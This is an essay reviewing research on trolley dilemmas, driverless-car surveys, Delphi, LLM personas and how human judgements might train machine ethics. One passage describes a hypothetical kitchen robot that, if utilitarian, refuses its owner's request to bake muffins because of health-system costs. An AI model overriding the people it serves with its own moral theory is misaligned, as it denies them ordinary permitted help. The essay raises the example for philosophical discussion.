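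The best predictor of the paid choices was a test of six puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. For each extra correct answer, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller loss throughout. This could reflect better reasoning about the greater good, or more careful reading, since people who do well on such puzzles also tend to read carefully. Callousness was a weaker predictor. People who scored higher on an average of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism were somewhat more likely to choose the smaller loss in the paid sacrifices, but Dickinson had not planned that analysis in advance. They were no more likely to destroy money pointlessly.

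Losing a dollar that the experiment provided is also a mild harm. Bostyn and Roets had raised a similar objection to earlier experiments by Colman and colleagues, in which participants decided which children would lose donated meals. Whatever participants chose, the children as a group ended up with more food than without the experiment. People may be more willing to take away a gift than to cause pain.

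### What virtual reality adds

Virtual reality lets people act out a killing without hurting anybody. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them empirical. People usually make the sacrifice more often when wearing a headset than when reading the story, and the difference is often much larger in the footbridge dilemma. The table shows five of the review's comparisons.

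| Dilemma | Year | People in the study | Sacrifice in text | Sacrifice in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 2014 | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Switch | 2020 | 60 | 77% | 82% |
| Footbridge | 2016 | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Footbridge | 2021 | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Footbridge | 2023 | 82 | 18% | 53% |

The 2016 comparison by Francis and colleagues compares a moral judgement with a choice. The 20% is the share of readers who found the push morally acceptable. Only 10% said they would push, so the gap between what people say they would do and what they do is wider than the table suggests.

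Researchers don't agree on why this happens. People in virtual reality can see the five workers, which may make the deaths harder to ignore. In the 2021 study, they gave more reasons about the people involved, while readers gave more reasons about themselves. But when the 2023 study made the consequences of inaction more vivid, people did not push more often. The findings on emotion also conflict. People who were more physically aroused made the sacrifice less often in one study of the switch case and more often in another.

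Virtual reality and the mouse experiment both suggest that people make more sacrifices than they predict on paper. But the virtual reality results may not show that people underestimate their own willingness to act, because participants know that nobody will die, however realistic the scene looks. They may push out of curiosity or because pushing is the only interesting thing to do, as in a video game.

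The same problem affects driving simulators. In one study of 189 people, about 70% were willing to sacrifice themselves to save five to seven pedestrians, far more than the 13% who accepted the lethal operation in the Liège transplant story. In another, with 15 people, nobody was. Jang and Wallraven (2024) found that people with fewer psychopathic traits and more utilitarian views were more likely to sacrifice themselves in a simulated accident. This makes sense, because self-sacrifice requires concern for others in a way that pushing a stranger does not. But they tested only 20 people, too few to reliably detect correlations below about 0.6.

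People in an emergency sometimes act without making a moral choice. In a 2020 simulator study, drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility, and more than a third failed to steer away from five pedestrians even when the other path was empty. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked left and right less often in the critical moments, so many may never have noticed that they had an alternative.

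### Are trolley problems too unrealistic?

*Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman and colleagues, 2014) argues that trolley problems are too far from ordinary moral life, and that people often find them funny when a real decision about killing would be sobering. If respondents treat the footbridge dilemma as a joke or a puzzle, they may answer without the feelings and doubts that would guide a real decision.

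Plunkett and Greene reply that trolley problems were never meant to stand in for real emergencies. They compare the problems to a flashing checkerboard, which vision scientists use because it produces a strong, clear response, even though people rarely see one. On this view, the contrast between people's answers to the switch and footbridge cases is useful because it shows that two processes compete within the same person. It would be just as informative if everyone gave the same pair of answers.

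This argument supports the original use of the stories better than it supports research on personality. A study that tests whether empathic or callous people push more often has to compare people with each other, and Plunkett and Greene consider that use secondary. They do cite patients with brain damage and people with psychopathy as evidence that the answers are related to real moral deficits. But these groups differ from other people far more than the students and online workers in most trait studies differ from each other.

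Everyday dilemmas, such as the Liège layoff story, are meant to address the criticism by using situations that respondents could encounter or at least take seriously. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* used another example, in which a vet infects animals with deadly diseases to find cures that could save many more. The researchers randomly varied whether and how they signalled the result they hoped for, and found no evidence that people adjusted their answers to please them. This is reassuring about one source of distortion, but people may still want to look good in their own eyes.

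A realistic story also leads people to draw on more of what they know about the world. Someone may refuse to lay off the spokesperson because they doubt the boss will keep his promise to the other five. The footbridge case is strange partly because philosophers removed such doubts. Even a believable story is hypothetical, so it can't show whether people would act as they say.

Real experiments can mislead too. *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts* (Vives and Caspar, 2025) uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments to illustrate the risk of building sweeping theories on a single set-up, and the mouse experiment carries the same risk. Gawronski and Ng call the evidence on predicting behaviour "rather mixed" and add that many studies measured both the answer and the behaviour only once. Asking people to make several real choices would give a steadier measure, but the shock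 experiment shows that the first choice changes what seems fair in the second.

### What is a hypothetical answer evidence of?

A hypothetical answer is weak evidence of what someone would actually do. People who accept more sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas are probably a little more likely to make one in the lab. Percentages are even less reliable for predicting how many people would act. If 10% of readers say they would push the man, the share of people who would do it on a real bridge may not be close to 10%, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

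An answer to a hypothetical dilemma is better evidence of what a person thinks is right than of what they would do, especially when researchers ask about many dilemmas. The mouse experiment fits this. Someone who thinks such sacrifices are wrong but makes one anyway should hesitate and feel bad about it, and students who had rated the sacrifices as less appropriate did. People's moral views matter even if they don't act on them because, as Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue, few people ever face a trolley-like decision, but everyone judges the decisions of others.

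Even so, a person's answer doesn't show why they chose it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, list the assumptions researchers need to infer "utilitarian" or "deontological" reasoning from a choice: people use no other kind of reasoning, each kind consistently leads to one option, and nobody makes a mistake. If half of respondents pull the lever, that half may have reasoned about outcomes and the other half about rules, but everyone may also have answered at random.

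We can't infer people's motives from their choices alone, even when the choices are real. In the human shock experiment, one participant felt that the person sitting alone was already unlucky, while the other two at least had each other. Someone who lets the pair receive the shock for that reason is acting out of sympathy for the lone person, but their response would be classed as deontological, as if they were following a rule against causing harm.

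## What happens when machines are built on these judgements?

A driverless car that can't avoid a crash follows rules that somebody wrote in advance. People's answers to trolley-like dilemmas could become some of those rules, so researchers have asked large numbers of people how such cars should behave. Respondents' roles also matter, because a car's buyer usually rides in it, while the people it might hit have no say in the purchase.

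### Approving of one car and buying another

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of lives saved.

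People were less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, 259 people rated their likelihood of buying two kinds of car from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a family member to save more pedestrians. Because the relative would die too, the gap reflects both self-preservation and love for one's family. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable they were with other people having it, but only 33 for buying it themselves.

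Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. If you could turn out to be anyone in the accident, as in the veil-of-ignorance exercise, you are safest when every car saves the larger group. But your own car's programming affects your safety mainly when you are inside it, where a protective car is always safer for you. Each buyer therefore has a reason to choose the protective car, whatever other people buy.

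A law could require every car to save the larger group, but respondents disliked this idea. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one regulated in this way. Bonnefon and colleagues infer that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the switch to cars that crash less often. This depends on whether people would really refuse to buy the regulated cars, and the researchers warn that they measured opinion at the start of a new public debate.

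### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves as passengers in the car, but not as pedestrians in front of it. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) assigned respondents the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer in seven studies. Respondents saw a picture of each of the two possible outcomes and clicked on the one they preferred.

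The first study analysed answers from 609 Americans about a choice between the lives of one passenger and one pedestrian. In the last study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 decisions, 28 in each role, about groups of one, two or four people. The table shows how often respondents sacrificed the pedestrians.

| Respondent's role | One against one, online | Mixed groups, up to 60 seconds | Mixed groups, under 5 seconds |
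|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 32% | 58% | 55% |
| Observer | 31% | 50% | 39% |
| Pedestrian | 23% | 43% | 32% |

People favoured their own side, but not overwhelmingly. In the online study, about two thirds of those who imagined being the passenger still chose the passenger's death. This result is hard to reconcile with the 23% approval in Bonnefon's second survey. Both teams recruited Americans online, so the difference probably comes from how they asked the question.

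Frank and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.87 between the passenger's and the pedestrian's roles in the laboratory study. Averaging the last two columns of the table gives 56% and 38%, an odds ratio of about 2.1. The published figure is probably higher because the percentages average over very different dilemmas. The gap of about 19 percentage points is half the gap between the boss and the spokesperson in the Liège layoff story.

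Time pressure also made people sacrifice the pedestrian less often. Frank and colleagues link quick answers to rule-based morality, but they acknowledge that a choice between one life and one life can't show whether people are following rules or counting lives. In the online comparison, they also removed people in the slow group who answered within seven seconds and people in the fast group who took longer, a quarter of the sample in all. They were therefore partly comparing people who decide quickly with people who decide slowly. The effect was much weaker in the laboratory (an odds ratio of 0.71, compared with 0.44 online), where the software enforced the limit and nobody had to be excluded.

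Small details of the pictures had large effects. In one study of 302 people, the pictures showed a self-driving car with its passenger either in the back or in the front left seat, where a driver would normally sit. Among people who imagined being the passenger, 18% sacrificed the pedestrian when the passenger sat in front, compared with 45% when the passenger sat in the back. Frank and colleagues suggest that people hold someone in the "driver's seat" partly responsible. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 50 people, but the seat also made a difference when all three roles were combined.

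In another study, respondents seemed to be more protective of pedestrians who crossed at a red light. The researchers then noticed that people might have thought the red light was for the car. They redrew the picture with separate lights for the car and the pedestrians, and in the laboratory the odds of sacrificing pedestrians who crossed on red were 3.6 times higher. A designer who relied on the first picture would have concluded that people want cars to give these pedestrians more protection, not less.

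### When do the roles disagree?

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people similar accidents in virtual reality. Participants watched the car veer each way and chose the more acceptable outcome. Their role made no reliable difference to their choices when the car had to endanger either children or adults, or people on either the road or the pavement.

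People's choices depended on their role when the car could spare two pedestrians by driving off a cliff with two people inside. The odds of accepting this were about five times higher for observers than for passengers, and about 3.6 times higher for pedestrians. When the car would hit a parked van instead, almost everyone, whatever their role, preferred to endanger the people in the car. Passengers were apparently more willing to risk a crash they might survive than to accept near-certain death.

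Observers, who had nothing at stake, were also less confident in their choices. Among participants who would endanger a larger group of adults to spare a group with children, observers' average confidence was 36 out of 100, while those who imagined being one of the pedestrians averaged between 56 and 59.

People who imagine different roles can agree more when more lives are at stake. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) asked people to choose between saving one passenger and saving one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Most people in every role, including those who imagined being the passenger, would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians. When there were several passengers in the car and one pedestrian in the road, preferences shifted towards sacrificing the pedestrian, even among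 people who imagined being that pedestrian.

The self-protective difference never disappeared, though. It shrank considerably as the number of pedestrians rose in the first sample, mostly young people recruited around a German university, but hardly shrank in the second, an online panel with an average age of 49. Results from student samples may therefore exaggerate how easily people set aside self-interest when many others are at risk.

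Mayer and colleagues also tested whether people had overstated their willingness to die in order to look good. They used a method that hides each person's answer. Participants consider two statements at once, for example a sensitive one and "I was born in November or December". They report only whether both or neither apply, or whether exactly one does. Nobody can tell from this what a particular person thinks, but researchers can work out the share for the whole group:

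π = (λ + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Here π is the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies, λ is the share who answer "both or neither", and q is the share born in those two months, about 1/6. If 30% answer "both or neither", π is (0.30 + 0.17 − 1) / (0.33 − 1), or about 80%.

The method gave no sign that people had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves. This makes it less likely that similar answers elsewhere, such as those of the Liège participants who accepted the lethal operation, were given mainly to impress researchers. Mayer and colleagues also measured participants' empathy with the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, so their data could help show whether more empathic passengers are more willing to die for pedestrians.

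People in the driver's seat behave much like Mayer's passengers. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) is the driving-simulator study mentioned earlier, in which most people sacrificed themselves to save larger groups. When their own lives were safe, 94% to 96% steered towards one person to spare two, four or six. When sparing a group meant driving off a cliff, the typical person became willing once the group had five members. Faulhaber and colleagues write that about half would do it to save one person, but the smallest group in those trials had two. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. They had driven into the group expecting injuries, which is a different decision from letting five people die.

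### Reminding buyers that they also walk

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that Bonnefon's dilemma arises because respondents thought only about being passengers, although people who buy driverless cars will still cross roads on foot. In two experiments with 300 people each, some participants read that they were the sole passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians. Others read that they could be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Two further groups read the same stories about a stranger.

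Everyone then divided £50,000 between a car that swerves and kills its passenger and a car that stays on course and kills the pedestrians. The table shows the average amount given to the car that swerves, calculated from the published differences and rounded to the nearest £1,000.

| Person in the story | Described only as the passenger | Could be the passenger or a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, first experiment | £20,000 | £40,000 |
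| Participant, second experiment | £22,000 | £39,000 |
| Stranger, first experiment | £30,000 | £41,000 |
| Stranger, second experiment | £31,000 | £40,000 |

Mentioning the second role doubled what people would pay for the swerving car in the first experiment and nearly doubled it in the second. A third experiment had similar results for willingness to buy each car and to ride in it, even when the story included a relative. Martin and colleagues conclude that the conflict between what people approve of and what they buy disappears once they consider both roles.

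They also argue that participants weren't just looking after themselves. They say their version, unlike the veil-of-ignorance exercise, gives people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so either car would kill them half the time. But the story doesn't include those odds. A participant who noticed that ten of the eleven people were pedestrians could reasonably expect to be one of them, and would have a selfish reason to prefer the car that swerves.

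A bigger difficulty with applying the result to real purchases is that participants in the experiment might be hit by the car they are paying for. But when real buyers are on foot, they are mostly at risk from other people's cars. Their own purchase determines what happens to them as passengers but does little for them as pedestrians. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people would want all cars to save the larger group than that they would buy such a car while their neighbours bought cars that protect their passengers.

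### What the Moral Machine asked

The best-known collection of answers comes from a website that didn't assign respondents a role. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that over 2 million people in 233 countries and territories made on the site. Visitors saw 13 accidents per session. In each, a driverless car had to kill one of two groups, and the question was "What should the self-driving car do?" The groups differed in features such as size, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.

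Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They favoured pedestrians over passengers only slightly. The researchers measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. When one group is young and the other old, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

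The visitors judged the accident as outside observers. In Frank's laboratory study, observers' choices fell between those of passengers and pedestrians, so the visitors' slight preference for pedestrians might well have disappeared if they had imagined sitting in the car. Collecting more answers from the same viewpoint would not reveal this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the effect of viewpoint.

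The visitors also chose to take part. Awad and colleagues say they probably resemble the internet-connected, technically minded people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. It would not have been feasible to test so many combinations of features on representative samples in hundreds of countries.

About 493,000 visitors filled in an optional survey on their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these reversed any of the nine preferences, and each changed them by less than 0.1. For example, men favoured female characters by 0.06 less than women did. The published text calls this "0.06 percentage point", but on a scale from 0 to 1 it means 6 percentage points. The survey didn't measure personality, so it can't show whether empathic and callous people want different cars. Individuals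 can also differ much more than demographic groups do, since a quarter of the choices between young and old went against the majority.

Countries differed more noticeably. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People in individualistic countries more strongly favoured saving the larger group. The widespread preference for sparing the young also conflicts with the rules that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set out in 2017, which say that cars must not distinguish between people by age.

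### Do people expect the same from a driver and a machine?

Researchers could use judgements of human drivers to program driverless cars only if people apply the same standards to both. *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, a 2023 article from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, gives another reason to compare judgements of the two, since harsher judgements of machines could complicate the introduction of driverless cars.

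In Bonnefon's fifth survey, 376 people considered either a driver or a car's software that could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether the driver or the software made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were more willing for the law to require it of software than of a human driver, but even for software, average support was below the midpoint of the scale.

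Kallioinen and colleagues compared judgements of human drivers and self-driving cars in an online study of 368 people, who watched short animations of one or the other. Participants imagined being the car's occupant, a pedestrian or an observer, and considered whether the car should sacrifice its occupant to save pedestrians. In all three roles, people became clearly more willing to have a self-driving car do this once there were two pedestrians rather than one. For human drivers, responses differed by role. Observers became clearly more willing only when there were four pedestrians, while people who imagined being a pedestrian already tended to favour the sacrifice when there was one.

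The researchers conclude that people want self-driving cars to minimise harm slightly more than they want human drivers to, but the evidence is weak. Whether a human or a computer was driving made no reliable difference overall in either the animations or the virtual reality study. The conclusion rests on complicated interactions between the driver, the respondent's role and the number of lives, and on where each group's increase became significant. For people who imagined being in a human-driven car, the increase from one pedestrian to two just missed significance (p = .06), so the researchers counted it as no change. A slightly larger sample might have removed that difference between human drivers and self-driving cars.

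One result is also hard to explain by self-interest alone. When the choice was between pedestrians, people who imagined standing in the path of a human-driven car became clearly more willing to have it swerve only when at least three people were in its path, even though swerving would have saved their own lives. They may have been reluctant to have a driver kill a bystander to save them, though people in the same position accepted this more readily from a self-driving car.

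### Delphi, a system trained on crowd judgements

In all these studies, people answer questions and a designer would still have to turn the answers into rules. Another approach is to train a system on many individual judgements and let it work out the pattern. AllenAI, an American research institute, did this with Delphi, which it released in October 2021. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, describe how its developers trained it:

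1. They started with T5-11B, a general-purpose language model.
2. They trained it on a collection of common-sense questions.
3. They then trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, compiled from five existing datasets.
4. Users could type in a new situation, and Delphi would label it good, bad or neutral and produce a short verdict.

Any principles Delphi followed had to come from the examples, because its developers did not program in a general principle such as "do not kill". They wanted to avoid the endless list of exceptions that such a principle needs.

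Online crowd workers supplied those judgements. Little else is known about the workers for some of the datasets. For the others, they resembled American users of Mechanical Turk in general, who tend to be younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers gave most weight to personal rights, care and fairness. This matched what they expected from young, English-speaking North Americans.

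Delphi's developers had tested it on a case much like the trolley driver's, and it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser and colleagues point out that this ranking reveals little about Delphi's principles. Someone who approves of killing one person to save four would give the same ranking, but so could someone who thinks both acts are wrong and killing four is worse. To tell these views apart, one has to ask whether killing the one person is acceptable at all.

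They came closer to this with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, turning each item into two opposing statements, such as one in which someone gives up a leg to save another person's life and one in which someone refuses to. Delphi's answers agreed with every item about impartial concern for others and with none of the items about harming some people to benefit a larger number. A person who gave these answers would look like the self-denying type on the scale.

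Delphi may have reached this profile without anything like that person's reasons. Its verdicts depended heavily on wording. On a different questionnaire, it agreed with all the original statements and rejected almost all their direct negations, so Fraser and colleagues had to write milder opposing versions to find any differences. It also seemed to treat "sometimes" as part of "always", while people usually take it to mean "not always". If its training had mainly taught it that sentences about torture or oppression describe bad things, it would reject the items about harm without weighing the people saved.

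Most people approve of turning the trolley, so a system that rejects every harm for the greater good doesn't simply reproduce the majority's view of sacrifice. The situations the crowd judged and the way researchers combined their answers also affect what the system learns. Fraser and colleagues cite critics of Delphi who objected that averaging moral judgements favours the majority's view without making it correct. Delphi dates from 2021, and none of this shows how current language models answer.

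### Language models with a borrowed personality

Researchers have also asked language models to answer as particular people would. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model's answers correlated at 0.95 with average human responses. A model could match the human average for every story and still give the same answers whoever it was supposed to be, so this correlation doesn't show that a model can imitate differences between people.

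They tested those differences in their own study, posted in January 2026, by using OpenAI's language model to create personas of 181 chief executives of drug and biotechnology companies. First, another program analysed each executive's interviews, news coverage and annual reports and scored them on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then gave the model these scores, along with details such as the executive's age and education, and told it to answer as that person.

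In a preliminary test with 25 executives, the personas' answers to a questionnaire about the same five concerns matched the supplied scores fairly well (correlations of 0.60 to 0.67) for every concern except authority (0.18). The match got worse when the model could also consult the executives' own words. Personas based only on details such as age, gender and career barely reflected the differences between the executives.

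The main test used six sacrificial dilemmas that 307 human participants had answered in a 2015 study by Crone and Laham. The researchers told the model to use one score at a time in one condition and let it draw on all five in the other. They repeated each condition five times because the same prompt can produce different answers. The table compares how each concern predicted acceptance of the sacrifice. A negative number means that people or personas who cared more about a concern accepted the sacrifice less.

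| Moral concern | Human participants | Personas, one score at a time | Personas, all scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | about −0.25 | direction varied | −0.11 to 0.04 |
| Purity | about −0.25 | direction varied | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | direction varied | positive in all five runs, but small |
| Fairness | positive, but small | direction varied | positive in four of five runs |
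| Authority | positive, but small | positive in all five runs | negative in four of five runs |

Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that the personas reproduce the structure of human moral reasoning with less emotional intensity, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The two links that are strongest in humans, with harm and purity, are close to zero in the personas when they use all their scores. With 181 personas, chance could produce coefficients of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the changes of sign are what we would expect if there were no link. The link with authority reversed when the researchers changed the instructions.

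They also say that the five concerns explain an amount of variation comparable to that in human samples. For personas using all their scores, the concerns explained between 0.3% and 1.5%. Human coefficients of −0.25, −0.25 and 0.21 would normally correspond to something nearer 10%, though the exact figure depends on how strongly the concerns correlate with each other.

The researchers suggest that the weak aversion to harm is realistic, because executives tend to reason in a calculating way. That is possible, but it can't be checked because the real executives never answered the dilemmas. The model may instead have made little use of the scores when it answered them. Building personas of ordinary people who had answered the same dilemmas would help to separate these explanations. If the link with harm were just as weak in those personas, the executives' way of thinking couldn't be the reason.

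The study didn't measure empathy or callousness. Of the five, concern about harm is the closest to empathic concern, and it is where the personas differed most clearly from people. This gives some reason to doubt that personas described as compassionate would show as large an increase in refusals of the sacrifice as compassionate people do, at least with the model used here. A model can repeat a description on a questionnaire much more easily than it can use that description to make a choice.

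A direct test for callousness would need about 300 personas, because the average human correlation between psychopathic traits and accepting the sacrifice is only 0.16. With 181, researchers can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.2 or more. They would also have to check that the model didn't exaggerate the personas' callousness, which could produce a correlation far stronger than the human one.

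## Should human answers be the target for machine ethics?

Even if engineers could build a system that reproduced human answers to dilemmas exactly, including the differences between compassionate and callous people, they would still have to decide whether it should act on those answers. The decision depends partly on whether the answers are evidence about what is right, votes by people with a stake in the outcome, or both.

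### The case for using people's answers

Philosophers have never agreed on one moral theory, so engineers who program a theory into a machine take sides. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, imagine a kitchen robot whose obese owner is unhappy and asks for another batch of muffins. The robot bakes them if it follows egoism on the owner's behalf, but refuses if it is utilitarian, because of the cost to the health system. Either way, it acts against the convictions of people who hold the other theory.

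People also have to live with the machines, including pedestrians who had no say in how a passing car was programmed. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that input from many kinds of people makes a system fairer, helps designers avoid missing something important, and makes the public more willing to accept the result.

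If designers publish the judgements of a broad group of people, outsiders can also check the designers' choices by seeing where a machine departs from those judgements and asking why. Developers train some language models to follow a "constitution", a list of written principles. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the researchers who introduced this method described their own choice of principles as "fairly ad-hoc".

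Using human answers also has a practical advantage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at spelling out rules for it. A machine can therefore learn standards that people would struggle to write down by using their comparisons of different behaviours.

Most of these arguments support giving people a say. Only the point about missing something important gives a reason to think their answers are correct. A fair vote, for example, can authorize a government to adopt a mistaken policy.

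### From "is" to "ought"

In the Liège layoff story, 92% of people in the boss's role would lay off the spokesperson. Concluding that a machine managing the company's staff should do the same requires a moral premise, such as "a machine should do what most people would do in the boss's place". A second survey could ask whether people accept that premise, but the result would only be another fact about opinion. Philosophers usually credit David Hume with the general point that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be the case without a moral premise.

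Human answers are sometimes the wrong target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who judge whether a text is harmful. If most of them don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their majority view will reproduce those tropes. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with the rating procedure, which may or may not be just. Yet *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI's moral reasoning, finds less work on representing and testing views about what is right than on what people think is right.

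Descriptive findings still matter to the moral question. They can show that we should trust an answer less, as when people in the driverless-car studies sacrificed the pedestrian far less often because the passenger sat in the front seat. They can also show that people would refuse to use a machine, which matters if the machine would otherwise save lives. In both cases the finding changes the conclusion only because we already hold a moral view, such as that where someone sits should not affect who dies.

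### Which role should the raters imagine?

Suppose a company pays people to label the layoff story to train a staffing system, and uses the majority's choice as the label. The table uses the shares that Nasello and colleagues found for each role. Its last column gives the chance that 11 raters, drawn at random from people like the participants, would produce the opposite label.

| Role the raters imagine | Would lay off the spokesperson | Majority label | Chance that 11 raters give the opposite label |
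|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 92% | Lay off the spokesperson | less than 0.01% |
| Spokesperson | 54% | Lay off the spokesperson | 39% |
| One of the five | 94% | Lay off the spokesperson | less than 0.01% |
| Equal mix of the three roles | 80% | Lay off the spokesperson | 1% |
| The six employees, in proportion | 87% | Lay off the spokesperson | 0.1% |

Every row has the same label, but a panel of spokespersons would give the opposite label about 40% of the time. Even with all 427 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the spokesperson's role runs from about 49% to 59%, so the true split could be 50/50.

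Halpern and colleagues report that many developers use the majority of raters' answers as the label and discard the rest as noise. A system trained that way gets the same label whether 54% or 94% of raters chose it.

Keeping the percentages helps, though only up to a point. Developers commonly fit a score *r* to each option with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer A to B depends on the gap between the two scores:

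share preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The gap in scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.44 for bosses, 1.39 for the equal mix and 0.16 for spokespersons. Further training then makes the system favour high-scoring options, with a strength β that the developers set. If the system starts out indifferent between the two options, its odds of choosing A become e^(β × gap). With the spokespersons' scores, it lays off the spokesperson 54% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 20, even though the spokespersons themselves were almost evenly split.

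Combining answers from different roles doesn't make the label neutral. An equal mix gives a third of the votes to people imagining they are a boss who keeps his job either way, and a proportional mix gives five-sixths to people imagining they keep their jobs if the spokesperson goes. Choosing the mix therefore largely settles the dilemma's central question, how much the number of people on each side should matter. Reporting each role's answers separately would be more honest. When the roles disagree as much as they do here, a designer has good reason not to let the machine act on the label alone.

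### Whose judgements should count?

Nasello concluded in his thesis that researchers have overestimated the role of empathy, and of personality in general, in answers to these dilemmas. This is reassuring for a large pool of raters, because a minority with unusual personalities would have little effect on the overall result. Suppose raters are evenly split on whether to accept a sacrifice, and the average correlation of 0.16 between psychopathic traits and acceptance holds all along the scale. Removing the tenth of raters with the strongest psychopathic traits would then lower acceptance from 50% to about 48.4%.

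Including people with borderline personality disorder would change the result even less. Suppose they made up 3% of raters and only 38% of them gave up the spokesperson's job, as the 2023 layoff result would predict for patients. Adding them to the Liège sample, which left out people with a psychiatric history, would lower the share who gave up the job from 54% to 53.5%.

A panel selected for similar traits can reverse the majority label when the vote is close. In the spokesperson's role, people one standard deviation above average in borderline traits would give up the job about 49% of the time, so a panel of such people would probably reverse the label. In the boss's role, the same panel would still lay off the spokesperson 90% of the time.

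Chance also affects the results of very small panels. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a preliminary check of a system's collective moral judgements against two groups of ten people each. A random panel of ten has a 7% chance of including at least three people from the most callous tenth of the population. Each person's answer also moves the result by ten percentage points, whatever their personality.

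Whether a designer could justify excluding callous raters depends on why raters are consulted. If they are consulted for evidence of what is right, their reliability matters, and people with strong psychopathic traits seem to pay less attention to moral norms. Conitzer and colleagues allow that some raters might count for more than others, for example because they have more experience, although this breaks the democratic rule that swapping two people's ballots should not change the result. But if raters are also consulted because the machines will affect them, excluding callous raters takes away their say.

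The argument for excluding callous raters is weak even if raters' answers serve only as evidence about what is right. It assumes that accepting the sacrifice is a mistake, but the raters were supposed to help determine whether it is. A designer who removes people for being callous also removes some who accept sacrifices for good reasons, and the remaining answers will look like a consensus against sacrifice. The questionnaires also rely on self-description, so anyone who wanted to stay in the pool could claim to be kind.

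Designers have no good reason to exclude raters for a borderline diagnosis. In the Liège follow-up, patients made much the same choices as other women, and feeling emotions intensely doesn't make a person's view of a layoff less informed. Designers can reasonably exclude raters who fail checks on whether they read the questions, provided everyone takes the same checks.

Another approach is to give more weight to the people a decision affects most. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing raters who are most exposed to a harm, partly because they know more about it, and mention giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Weighting by exposure suits cases like abusive language, where one group bears nearly all the harm. It doesn't settle the layoff story, because the spokesperson and each of his five colleagues stand to lose the same thing.

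### Should the machine copy judgements or choices?

The Liège participants said what they would do, but nobody asked them what they thought was right. Some of the 46% of spokespersons who kept their own jobs may well have thought that the group should come first. A staffing system has no job of its own to protect, so it makes little sense for it to copy their choice.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a survey about a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most people might say they would enjoy using it, yet many of them might also think developers shouldn't build it. Adding up their answers about enjoyment doesn't show what they think is right once they consider the writers.

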